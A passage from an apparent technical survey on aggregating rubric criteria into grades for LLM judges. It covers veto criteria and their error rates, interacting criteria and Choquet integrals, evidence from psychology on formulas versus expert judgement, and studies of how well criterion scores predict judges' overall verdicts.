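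If the grade only has to separate passes from failures, the veto criterion can have a smaller weight. The pass mark must be higher than $W$, so that no answer can reach it without meeting the veto criterion. With the same ten ordinary criteria and a veto weight of 3, the total is 13 and a pass mark of 11 works. An answer that meets the veto criterion can miss at most two others and still pass. With a veto weight of 1, the pass mark has to be 11 out of 11, so an answer that misses any criterion fails.

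A large weight does not reliably imitate a veto when scores are graded. If the veto criterion has a weight of 11 but two answers differ on it by only 0.05, the difference is worth 0.55 points, less than one ordinary criterion. A heavier weight reduces the difference at which this happens but does not eliminate the problem. Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued formula can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous criteria.

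With the raw judge scores that Fan and colleagues studied, the condition applies to each weight multiplied by its reward gain. If the judge is unsure about the veto criterion and that criterion's gain is 8, while ten ordinary criteria of weight 1 have gains of 22 each, the veto needs a weight above 27.5 to outweigh them, and even then it does so only on average.

### What vetoes cost

A mistaken verdict on an ordinary criterion costs an answer a few points. On a veto criterion it can sink the answer. Suppose a rubric has five veto criteria and the judge wrongly fails each of them 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a flawless answer fails is

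$$1-0.95^5 = 0.226,$$

or more than one in five. With ten such criteria it is 40 percent. A sum over the same five criteria, equally weighted, would give flawless answers an average of 0.95.

The judge's errors on the five criteria may not be independent. If it wrongly fails each criterion 5 percent of the time, the share of flawless answers that fail ranges from 5 percent, when all five errors always occur together, to 25 percent, when no two ever do. If the errors are independent, keeping the total at 5 percent requires an error rate of only about 1 percent on each criterion.

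These errors also make a failing grade less informative. If 800 of 1,000 answers are flawless, the other 200 each violate exactly one veto criterion, and the judge misses 10 percent of real violations, the veto rejects about 181 flawless answers and 184 bad ones. About half of its rejections are therefore mistakes. It still catches 92 percent of the bad answers, so the false rejections may be acceptable if passing a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one.

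Judging each criterion three times and taking the majority verdict would lower the false-failure rate per criterion from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, and the chance of at least one false failure across five criteria from 22.6 percent to 3.6 percent. But this again assumes independent errors, and the same judge given the same text is likely to repeat its mistake. Repetition also wouldn't correct systematic errors, such as those of Zhang and colleagues' word-for-word test, which they acknowledge rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call hard gates brittle under noisy judges for similar reasons, and discount the dependent credit instead of removing it.

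Another drawback of veto criteria is that they produce ties. If answers meet each of five veto criteria 80 percent of the time, independently, 67 percent of them fail at least one. With a cap of zero, all of those answers get the same grade. In reinforcement learning, where the update depends on differences within a group of answers, such ties can leave the model nothing to learn from. A weak model that meets each of the five criteria half the time produces a passing answer once in 32 attempts on average, so 78 percent of groups of eight contain no passing answer.

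Pass/fail scores cause ties even in a plain sum. When Fan and colleagues converted Mistral-7B's raw scores on PointRubric to pass or fail, the share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.30 to 31.41 percent. Their measure counts a tie as an error if one answer actually meets more criteria. A veto creates more ties by merging many of the remaining score levels.

A strict veto also ignores severity because all vetoed answers tie at zero. An answer that slightly overstates a dose gets the same score as one that recommends a lethal dose. The minimum rule keeps the difference if the judge gives graded scores. Another option, described in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), is to multiply the weighted sum by penalty factors between 0 and 1 that shrink as violations grow. But this again lets high scores on other criteria partly compensate for a violation. With a factor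 of 0.3, a failing answer with a weighted sum of 0.9 gets 0.27 and beats a passing answer with 0.25.

The ELECTRE family of decision methods applies vetoes to comparisons between two options. In *Electre-Score* (2019), a large enough deficit on one criterion counts against the claim that option *a* is at least as good as option *b*, even if *a* is better on most others. How much it counts depends on the size of the deficit. The same option can therefore be vetoed against a strong rival but not a weak one, so this kind of veto suits pairwise judging better than absolute grading.

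All these rules require a decision about which criteria should get special treatment. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the model that writes the rubric labels each criterion as a hard rule or a principle. The error arithmetic is a reason to keep the list of vetoes short and limited to criteria that the judge can check reliably.

### When one criterion changes the value of another

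A veto limits how much other criteria can contribute, but it still treats each of them as a merit. But an exact dose helps a patient only if the drug is right, and confidence works in a similar way. A grader might reasonably rank the four combinations of correctness and confidence like this:

1. correct and confident
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and confident

Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and $f$ be 1 if it is confident. As with the dose, the sum $ac+bf$ cannot fit this ranking, because the order of the top two requires $b>0$ and the order of the bottom two requires $b<0$. No other additive score can fit it either.

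Vetoing wrong answers would keep them at the bottom, but under every rule in the table above, making a wrong answer more confident never lowers its grade.

A product term fixes the problem. The score

$$2c - f + 2cf$$

gives the four combinations 3, 2, 0 and −1, in the right order. Confidence costs a point by itself, and the product, which represents the interaction, returns two points if the answer is also correct.

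A rubric writer can make a weighted sum reward confidence in correct answers and penalize it in wrong ones by changing the criteria. Let $c$ be 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be 1 when the answer is either correct and confident or wrong and hedged, and 0 otherwise. Then $2c+m$ is 3 for a correct, confident answer, 2 for a correct, hedged one, 1 for a wrong, hedged one and 0 for a wrong, confident one. Because $m$ depends on both correctness and confidence, the judge has to determine whether the answer is correct before it can score $m$.

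Such reversals are also common outside grading. *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2017) gives the example of thermal comfort. People like some wind when the air is hot, and the best temperature is in the middle of its range, so neither more wind nor more heat is always better.

In principle, a weighted sum of products can express any rule for turning pass/fail criteria into a grade. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, cite Hammer and Rudeanu's result that every such rule can be written this way, with one coefficient for each combination of criteria. For ten criteria, a plain sum needs ten weights, including all the pairs adds 45, and including every non-empty combination brings the total to 1,023. Few rubrics would come with enough graded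 examples to estimate them all.

### Complementary and redundant criteria

Most interactions change how much a criterion is worth, but not whether meeting it raises or lowers the score. Two criteria are complementary if meeting both is worth more than the sum of meeting each alone, and redundant if meeting both is worth less than that sum. Criteria that reward a formula and the values to put into it are complementary, since neither is much use without the other. Two criteria that reward showing the same calculation are redundant.

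A weighted sum also can't represent some interactions between criteria. Suppose a reader prefers a summary to the formula alone, and a caveat to the values alone, but prefers the formula with its values to the summary with its caveat. The first two preferences require the summary and caveat together to have more weight than the formula and values together, while the third requires the opposite.

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, generalises the weighted sum to handle such cases. It assigns a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion. These group weights are called a capacity, written $\mu$. The empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. For two criteria with $x_1\ge x_2$, the integral is

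$$C = x_2 + (x_1-x_2)\,\mu(\{1\}).$$

The answer scores at least $x_2$ on both criteria, so $x_2$ counts in full. The excess on the better criterion is multiplied by the weight that criterion has alone.

Take one answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and another with 0.6 for both. If each criterion alone has a weight of 0.3, the lopsided answer gets $0.3+0.6\times0.3=0.48$. Other weights give different results:

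| Weight of each criterion alone | Lopsided answer | Even answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (complementary) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (no interaction) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 (redundant) | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The integral is the minimum at 0, the ordinary average at 0.5, and the maximum at 1. It can also express a veto, as *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) notes. If every group of criteria that excludes accuracy has a weight of zero, the grade can never exceed the accuracy score.

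Like the minimum, the integral compares scores across criteria, which requires a common scale. Timonin argues that this usual assumption is rarely justified in practice. Even with a common scale, the integral can't represent some preferences. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a dean who ranks six students by their grades in mathematics and physics. One capacity reproduces the order of the first three students and another the order of the other three, but no single capacity reproduces both. The proposed solution is to let the capacity change with the level of the grades.

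The standard Choquet integral also cannot represent a ranking that favours confidence in correct answers and hedging in wrong ones. A wrong, confident answer meets only the confidence criterion, and a wrong, hedged answer meets neither criterion. Adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight, so the confident answer can't rank below the hedged one. If hedging is scored as the merit instead, a correct, confident answer can't rank above a correct, hedged one.

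*Discrete integrals based on comonotonic modularity* (2013) describes a signed version without that restriction. For example, correctness alone could have weight 2, confidence alone −1, and both together 3. With these weights, the signed integral matches the product formula exactly on pass/fail scores but differs from it on graded scores. For an answer with a correctness score of 0.8, the product formula's result keeps rising as confidence rises to 1. The signed integral's result rises until confidence reaches 0.8 and then falls, so it favours answers whose confidence matches their correctness. Because the two formulas agree on all four pass/fail combinations, a grader's ranking of those combinations cannot show which formula is right for graded scores.

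### Options that no weights select

When a grader picks the best of three or more answers, a weighted sum can exclude an undominated answer whatever the weights. Suppose three answers have these scores out of 10:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 10 | 0 |
| Terse | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

Suppose an exhaustive answer scores 10 and 0 on two criteria, a terse answer scores 0 and 10, and a balanced answer scores 4 on both. None dominates another, because each pair of answers ranks differently on the two criteria. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the exhaustive answer gets $10w$, the terse one $10(1-w)$ and the balanced one always 4. At least one of the first two gets 5 or more, so the balanced answer never wins under a weighted sum. It does win under the minimum rule, which ranks answers by their lowest criterion score, because its minimum is 4 and the other two have minimums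 of 0.

On a graph, the balanced answer lies below the straight line between the other two. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for such points. The boundary of a set's convex hull is the set's outer edge, with straight lines bridging any dents. A weighted sum finds only undominated points on that boundary. If the balanced answer scored 6 on both criteria, it would lie above the line and win under equal weights. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when the undominated points form a curve that bends inwards, only the points at its ends can win.

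The same geometry explains why the balanced answer ranks lower under a weighted sum. It scores 4 on both criteria, while giving the exhaustive answer half the time and the terse one otherwise averages 5 on both. But each reader gets only one answer, so with that mix every reader gets one that is far too long or far too short.

The linear scales cause the problem here, because an additive score can still pick the balanced answer if the scales are curved. For example, if value equals the square root of each score, the balanced answer averages 2 under equal weights and the other two average 1.58.

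This limit does not apply to pass/fail criteria. A grader can make any undominated answer score highest by putting large weights on the criteria that answer meets and tiny weights on the rest. A rival with different scores must miss at least one of the heavily weighted criteria, since otherwise it would dominate the answer, so its total is lower. However, those weights may be wrong for the next set of answers.

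## What studies of human judges found

Researchers usually check an LLM judge against people's overall verdicts. If a weighted sum ranks one answer higher and a reader prefers the other, the researchers count the sum as wrong. This makes the reader's holistic judgement the standard, although psychologists have questioned the accuracy of such judgement since the 1950s.

### Formulas against experts

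In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the information over informally, sometimes with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. An LLM judge doing whole-list scoring is much like the expert in the clinical method.

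Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared expert judgement with formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest, roughly half, showed no large difference.

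In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) analysed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. With one partial exception, the expert had all the information the formula used, and often had more. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what later happened.

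| Outcome | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The table gives the formulas two columns because weights fitted to one group partly fit that group's quirks. The first column estimates how well the ideal weights would predict, and the second estimates how well weights from one sample would predict for new people. On the second, stricter estimate, the formula's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes. The training row is based on only two samples.

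If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the formula's correlation of 0.44 means that it puts about 65 of every 100 random pairs of workers in the right order. Holistic judgement's correlation of 0.28 means about 59, compared with 50 by chance. The formula is clearly better, but neither method is good.

These studies often include only people whom an organisation had already hired or admitted, which tends to lower the correlations. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this, but they expect that a correction would widen the gap. It could instead narrow the gap in studies where the organisation selected people using the experts' own ratings, because this reduces the range of those ratings most.

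A study of Hodgkin's disease is closer to rubric grading, because the same experts gave both the separate scores and the overall verdict. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression, a statistical method that fits weights to known outcomes, did predict survival from the features they had coded, so the doctors had noticed useful information but combined it badly.

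### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' disadvantage with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people infer something they cannot observe from cues they can. The model splits the correlation between judgements and outcomes, $r_a$, into two parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues. $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own ratings, which measures how consistently she applies her weights. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when her weights are good. $C$ measures whether her departures from her usual weights predict anything about the outcome that the best formula misses.

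Suppose $R_e=0.6$, $R_s=0.75$, $G=0.8$ and $C=0$. The judge's ratings correlate with the outcome at $0.8\times0.6\times0.75=0.36$. A formula fitted to her ratings uses her average weights but applies them the same way every time, so it correlates at $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. She would need a $C$ of about 0.23 to match the formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of lens-model studies in which $C$ was typically zero or very small.

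Dawes reports a study in which graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. For every judge, a linear formula fitted to the judge's predictions was more accurate than the predictions themselves.

One apparent exception depended on how the data were scaled. In a study of 43 loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the officers were right 74 percent of the time and the models of them 72 percent. But several of the financial ratios behind the predictions had very skewed distributions. When the psychologist Lewis Goldberg rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled.

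Still, experts sometimes know something that a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In a rubric, the broken leg would be a veto criterion missing from the list. Experts can be right about such cases even when $C$ is near zero, which means only that their insights add little on average, perhaps because they also overrule the formula when they shouldn't.

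### Why rough weights predict well

Dawes showed that a formula's success often does not depend on fitting its weights carefully. He calls a linear model "improper" if its weights come from something other than an optimal fit to the outcome, such as intuition, a model of a judge, or a decision to weight everything equally. He and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, drawing 10,000 sets for each task and fixing only the direction of each variable. The table shows average correlations with the true values.

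| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

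Equal weights beat the judges in every row, and beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. Fitted weights lost partly because they need a lot of data. According to Dawes, they overtake equal weights only with about 15 to 20 cases per variable. The grade predictions had 90 students and ten variables, or nine cases per variable. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 variables, and the fitted weights did much better than equal weights there.

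The other reason is that totals change little when the weights do, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Take two criteria $X$ and $Y$ with the same spread, and compare the total $X+2Y$ with the total $2X+Y$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the criteria, the correlation between the two totals is

$$\frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}.$$

Even though one total gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$ and the other does the reverse, the two totals correlate at 0.80 when the criteria are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 when the criteria correlate at 0.5.

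The same formula shows that rough weights can fail when the criteria are negatively correlated. If the criteria correlate at −0.5, the two totals correlate at only 0.50, and at −0.8 the totals are uncorrelated. Completeness and brevity could easily be negatively correlated like this, since adding to an answer usually makes it longer. A test set made up only of conflict pairs has a similar problem.

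Equal weighting also requires comparable scales. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add a test score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 without standardising them first. It must also be known whether higher values of each variable are better or worse, and this must hold whatever the values of the others. That rules out criteria like giving the exact dose of a drug, which is an improvement only if the drug is the right one.

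A sum loses less accuracy when the interactions between criteria are milder. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. An equal-weight sum of the three properties still correlated at 0.97 with that value. If the scores were normally distributed, the sum would put about 8 percent of pairs of ellipses in the wrong order, so a sum can closely approximate a rule with interactions and still get particular cases wrong.

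An average correlation does not show how much those cases matter. Goldberg devised a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis that outperformed clinicians. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it because it made obvious errors. He clearly considers this a poor reason, and it would be one if the clinicians made more errors that were equally serious. But if the formula's errors were far more harmful, its higher accuracy might not justify using it.

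### Quality without an outcome

In all these studies, the researchers could check both methods against an outcome outside the judgement, such as grades, a later diagnosis or survival. Some LLM outputs can be checked in the same way, for example by running code against tests. But an essay or an explanation often has no later outcome that would show whether a grader was right. The finding that formulas predict outcomes better therefore does not show that a weighted sum measures the quality of an essay better.

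Dawes would use a formula even when nobody can measure the outcome. For example, graduate schools would like to predict what he calls "professional self-actualization", which has no good definition and would take decades to observe. But it probably rises with intelligence and past accomplishment, so he proposes adding up indicators of those.

He gives an example from Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each. Since the policymakers disagreed about the weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders equally. The winning bullet dominated the police's existing one, meaning it was better on all three properties,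 and the city council accepted it. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated.

The Denver procedure worked because people could agree on a short list of properties beforehand. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that this is often impossible for student work. Teachers sometimes find that a piece they consider brilliant scores only moderately on the listed criteria, or that a piece with high scores is mediocre as a whole. They also notice merits and faults that aren't on the list. For instance, a history essay might show that the question rests on a false premise, when the rubric gives marks only for the causes it lists. The teacher can then either ignore this merit or reward it by raising the score on a listed criterion.

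Sadler argues that a longer list of criteria doesn't solve this, because the qualities that matter depend on the work, and more criteria bring more overlap. He recommends that teachers judge the work as a whole and then explain the judgement using whichever criteria are relevant.

His argument is strongest where the criteria are part of what quality means. The clarity of an essay, for example, is part of how good the essay is, whereas a student's test score is only evidence about her future performance. Expert readers may have no better definition of an essay's overall quality than their own considered judgement. Even so, a single teacher's judgement can be wrong. Her overall grade may differ from the rubric total because the rubric is missing a criterion, because she is tired, or because the previous essay in the pile influenced her. Knowing whether other teachers would agree with her helps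 to tell these causes apart.

### Pooling many verdicts

Comparative judgement is a way to find out. Judges see two pieces of work at a time and say which is better, with no rubric to score. A statistical model then places all the pieces on one scale by assuming that the probability of piece $i$ beating piece $j$ depends on the difference between their qualities:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

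Here $\theta_i$ is the estimated quality of piece $i$. A difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of 2 gives the better piece an 88 percent chance. The standard measure of reliability is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that does not come from estimation error.

*The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Alastair Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.96 when 54 judges compared writing by about 1,000 primary-school pupils, well above the reliability of ordinary essay marking. But Pollitt's method uses earlier results to pair pieces of similar quality, and Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that this adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. In his simulations, the figure could be high even when the judges chose at random.

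The reliability also describes the pooled result, not any one judge. A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 comparative-judgement exercises by San Verhavert and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37. This fits the lens model, since averaging removes much of the inconsistency that makes individual judges less accurate. Kuncel and colleagues likewise think that averaging several raters has the most potential to improve expert judgement. One annotator's preference is therefore a much weaker standard for an LLM judge than a ranking built from dozens of comparisons.

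Pooling judgements cannot remove a bias that the judges share. If they all favour long essays, they will agree with each other, so reliability will be high even though the results are biased.

### Rubrics, agreement and halo effects

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic (with a separate score for each criterion), specific to the topic, and combined with sample answers or rater training. They did not find that using a rubric is enough to make scores valid, and graders can agree closely when they all apply the same incomplete list of criteria.

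In analytic scoring, the scores for different criteria are also less independent than they look, because of halo effects. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique correlated at 0.31 with their ratings of intelligence and 0.39 with their ratings of leadership. He thought these correlations were too high to be real and concluded that the officers' general impression of each man influenced every rating. The correlations alone can't prove this, since the qualities themselves may be correlated to some extent.

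Experiments rule that out by keeping the rated quality the same. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students generally denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings.

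In 2014, John Malouff and colleagues found a similar effect in grading. They randomly assigned 159 university graders to watch a good oral presentation by a student, a poor one by the same student, or none. All of them then graded the same piece of written work. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the written work higher marks than those who had seen the poor one.

When one person gives both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, a halo effect makes the two agree more than they would if scored independently. A study could then find that a weighted sum closely reproduces people's verdicts mainly because the verdicts influenced the scores. But the verdict need not determine the scores completely. When doctors coded the Hodgkin's biopsies, their separate codes predicted survival even though their overall ratings did not.

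### Peer review

Scientific peer reviewers often score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation, usually without any rule connecting the two. Carole Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, points out that each reviewer must convert a paper's various strengths and weaknesses into one measure of merit. For example, if reviewers systematically put novelty ahead of sound methods, journals will publish too many surprising results that don't hold up. This bias can arise even if every criterion score is accurate, because it comes from how reviewers combine the scores.

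Different reviewers may also combine the same scores differently, so a paper's fate depends partly on who reviews it. Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia (2021), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, try to remove this element of luck by learning one mapping from criterion scores to recommendations for the whole community. Let $x_{ia}$ be the list of criterion scores that reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ her overall recommendation. They look for the function $f$ that minimises

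$$\left[\sum_i\left(\sum_a |y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})|^p\right)^{q/p}\right]^{1/q}.$$

The function has to be monotone, meaning that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the recommendation, but it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It can include thresholds, vetoes and many interactions, though not reversals like the one between confidence and correctness.

The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how much large disagreements count, within one reviewer's papers and between reviewers. There is no true recommendation to test them against, so Noothigattu and colleagues chose them by requiring three properties in a simplified case where everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the mapping should give it too. If one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's throughout, the mapping should not rank it lower. No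 reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to her own opinion by misreporting it. They proved that only $p=q=1$ meets all three requirements, which amounts to minimising the sum of absolute differences.

Suppose, for example, that three reviewers give a paper identical criterion scores but recommend 3, 7 and 8 out of 10. Minimising the absolute differences from their recommendations gives the median, 7, while minimising the squared differences gives the mean, 6. If the first reviewer exaggerates and recommends 1 instead of 3, the median stays at 7 but the mean drops to 5.3.

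Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, whose reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence on the learned recommendation, as a weighted sum assumes, but writing and relevance did not. Very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it, but differences in the middle of the scale hardly mattered, so no single weight can describe the effect of writing.

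When the researchers used the learned mapping to select as many papers as the conference had accepted, about 79 percent of those selected had also been accepted by the conference, so roughly one accepted paper in five would have been rejected. Changing the reviewers might have displaced more papers, judging by a 2014 experiment at another large AI conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

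## How well criterion scores account for overall verdicts

The conference reviewers scored each paper on several criteria and also gave a recommendation, so researchers could compare the two. Researchers have since collected both kinds of judgement from LLM judges and from people who compare LLM outputs. If a rater's overall verdict is roughly a weighted sum of her own criterion scores, a formula with suitable weights should reproduce it.

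### Predicting a judge's verdict from its own scores

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how well criterion scores account for overall verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries from chatbot users. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion it picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the same output, it then considers how much each criterion should count for the task and gives an overall verdict using the same labels.

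Feuer and colleagues converted the labels to numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted the weights that best predict the overall verdict:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k f_{ik}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ik}$ is the score on criterion $k$, $\beta_k$ is the fitted weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict the formula does not explain. A second formula adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The squares let a criterion matter more at one end of its scale, and the products let the effect of one criterion depend on the score on another. With five criteria, this raises the number of coefficients from 6 to 21.

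The measure of fit is the share of variance in the verdicts that the formula explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(o_i-\hat o_i)^2}{\sum_i(o_i-\bar o)^2}$$

where $\hat o_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar o$ the average one. A perfect formula has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an $R^2$ of 0.

| Judge | Explained, linear | Explained, with squares and products | Unexplained |
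|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products added only 2 to 4 percentage points, so two-way interactions account for little of what the weighted sum misses. Interactions could still matter in conflict pairs, since those pairs would barely affect these figures if they are rare.

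Some of the poor fit for DeepSeek-R1-32B may come from data processing. When Feuer and colleagues could not extract a score from a judge's output, they recorded "no preference". Without reasoning, this happened to 13 to 21 percent of that judge's criterion scores, compared with 0.06 percent for GPT-4o-mini. But if a random fifth of the comparisons had criterion scores recorded this way and genuine verdicts, the explained share would fall by only about a fifth, which is far too little to explain a fit near 10 percent.

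### What a low fit can mean

Feuer and colleagues interpret a poor fit as a sign that the judge deviates from its rubric. However, they prompt the judge to weight the criteria to suit each task, while their regression fits one set of weights to all tasks. Suppose a judge scores two uncorrelated criteria with the same spread, and its verdict equals its score on the first criterion for half of the queries and on the second for the other half. The criterion scores fully determine every verdict, but the best single set of weights explains only half of the variance in verdicts.

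Coarse verdicts also lower the fit. Suppose each of five unrelated criteria is equally likely to favour either answer, and the judge picks whichever answer wins on more of them. This judge applies an equal-weight sum without error, but a linear formula explains only 70 percent of the variance in its verdicts, because a 5–0 win and a 3–2 win produce the same verdict. Adding squares and products of the scores to the formula doesn't help. A linear formula also explained 70 percent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because GPT-4o-mini had five labels to choose from and its criterion scores were closely related, both of which should improve the fit.

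Randomness in the scores or verdicts also leaves some of the variance in verdicts unexplained, and so does any quality that influences the verdict but isn't on the list of criteria. If a judge would give a different verdict when asked again, no criterion scores can predict its verdicts perfectly. Asking for every verdict twice would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from this inconsistency.

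The fitted weights are even harder to interpret than the fit. Averaged across the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse. If two criteria always had the same score, any division of the weight between them would fit equally well. When five criteria all correlate with each other at 0.93, estimating one weight to a given precision takes about 11 times as many comparisons as it would with unrelated criteria. A small fitted weight for safety would therefore be weak evidence that the judge ignores safety.

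High correlations don't prove that the judge cannot tell the criteria apart, because a very weak model will lose on almost every criterion. The models in this test ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. When Feuer and colleagues scored some criteria in isolation, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The fit is much better for whole models. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgements into leaderboard ratings, the linear formula explained 99.8 percent of the variance and the longer formula explained all of it. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty in the individual verdicts. Pooling many verdicts also cancels random noise, so a formula can fit model ratings almost perfectly and still fit single comparisons poorly. The longer formula's perfect fit may mean even less, because each set contained only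 10 to 12 models, and a formula with 21 coefficients can match that few ratings exactly, whatever they are.

### Newer judges and more criteria

All four of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers 21 judges, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judges chose the overall winner in 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, they also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth and factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and used the result only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

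They then fitted a weighted sum of the attributes to each judge's own overall choices. On pairs held out from the fitting, the sum predicted the judge's choice correctly 82 percent of the time on average across 19 judges, with a range of 72 to 87 percent. These figures exclude two small judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second.

The figure was also 82 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, apparently the same model whose verdicts Feuer and colleagues could hardly predict. Its verdicts are therefore not mostly random in general, and the earlier result probably depends on the five criteria, the prompt or the way the judge produced its scores.

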